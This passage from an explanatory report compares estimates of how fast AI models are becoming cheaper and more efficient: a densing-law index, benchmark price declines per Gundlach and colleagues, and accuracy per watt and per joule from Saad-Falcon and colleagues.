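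The estimate is also very uncertain. Estimates for individual levels of the index ranged from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold fall in training computation per year, and were often based on only a handful of models. The median was 16-fold, and the figure of 60 is an average weighted by the researcher's own judgement. One objection was that some trends start from models trained with unusually large amounts of computation, such as Llama-3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Removing those two left the median at 16 but lowered the average to 44. Overall, the researcher expected a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance of a value between 2 and 200.

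### Why prices fall at a different rate

Xiao and colleagues compare the price of GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022, with that of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which performed better and cost $0.075 in August 2024, 267 times less. They estimate that the price halved about every 2.6 months, faster than density doubled, and attribute the difference to better software for running models. Some of that software speeds up memory access, and some skips calculations that hardly affect the result.

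The software that runs a model can greatly affect its efficiency. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, a cloud system that processed 64 requests together got 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule as one that processed a single request at a time. That gain required no change to the model and is at least as large as a year of progress at the densing law's rate. Prices also include the provider's profit, or its losses if it sells below cost to attract customers. Prices can therefore fall without any model getting smaller or better.

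A price per token also leaves out how many tokens the model uses. Gundlach and colleagues avoided this by multiplying each model's token prices by the tokens it used on an entire benchmark. They then fitted:

log(price of the run) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × time

Here logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), and β2 gives the rate at which the price falls for a constant score. Their main estimate uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. For GPQA Diamond, they had 138 prices for 93 models. For SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, they had only 21 prices, and the result is so uncertain that it is consistent with no progress.

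Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year is well below earlier ones based on token prices. Cottier and colleagues, whom they cite, found that prices fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues counted tokens as well as prices and used many more models per benchmark. Their data also begin in April 2024, which leaves out the first price cuts after ChatGPT.

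Price declines also varied widely around the average. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group. When the researchers included every model instead of only the best-value ones, the price declines were smaller by almost a factor of two.

To isolate technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models. Any company can offer these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining improvement was about 3-fold a year, much slower than the densing law's 11-fold. Longer answers probably explain part of the difference, because many of the new models reason at length. The benchmarks and periods also differ, and the densing law's effective sizes magnify gains at high scores.

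Gundlach and colleagues say their figure of 3 is similar to the 3.1-fold gain that Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to better models. But the 3.1-fold gain took two years, so the annual gain was about 1.8-fold.

The average price of running a benchmark, however, stayed the same or rose over the period, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. A single run of SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars on some models.

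### Accuracy per watt

Saad-Falcon and colleagues divide a model's average accuracy by the average power the chip draws. This ratio rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. They attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips. This is the slowest growth in the table, mainly because the measure doesn't compare models at a fixed score.

The average share of questions answered successfully rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025, which gives the factor of 3.1. Dividing each share by the reported accuracy per watt shows that average power fell from about 293 watts to 171 watts, which gives the factor of 1.7.

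The model factor is therefore a ratio of two scores and can't be compared with a fall in parameter count, and the same is true of the doubling of index scores on laptops. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so from 71.3% it can rise by only another factor of 1.4.

Accuracy per joule rose more, by a factor of 18, because newer chips also finish sooner. The researchers again attribute a factor of about 3 to models and 5.9 to chips. They give the period as two years in the text and 16 months in a chart, so the yearly factor in the table ranges from 4 to 9.

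Improvements from models and from chips are harder to separate for energy. Mixtral 8x7B, the 2023 model, uses about 12.9B parameters per token, while gpt-oss-120B, the 2025 model, uses 5.1B, so each token needs about 2.5 times less arithmetic on any chip. If the factor of 5.9 is simply the fall in energy per question, it includes this saving from the model's design.
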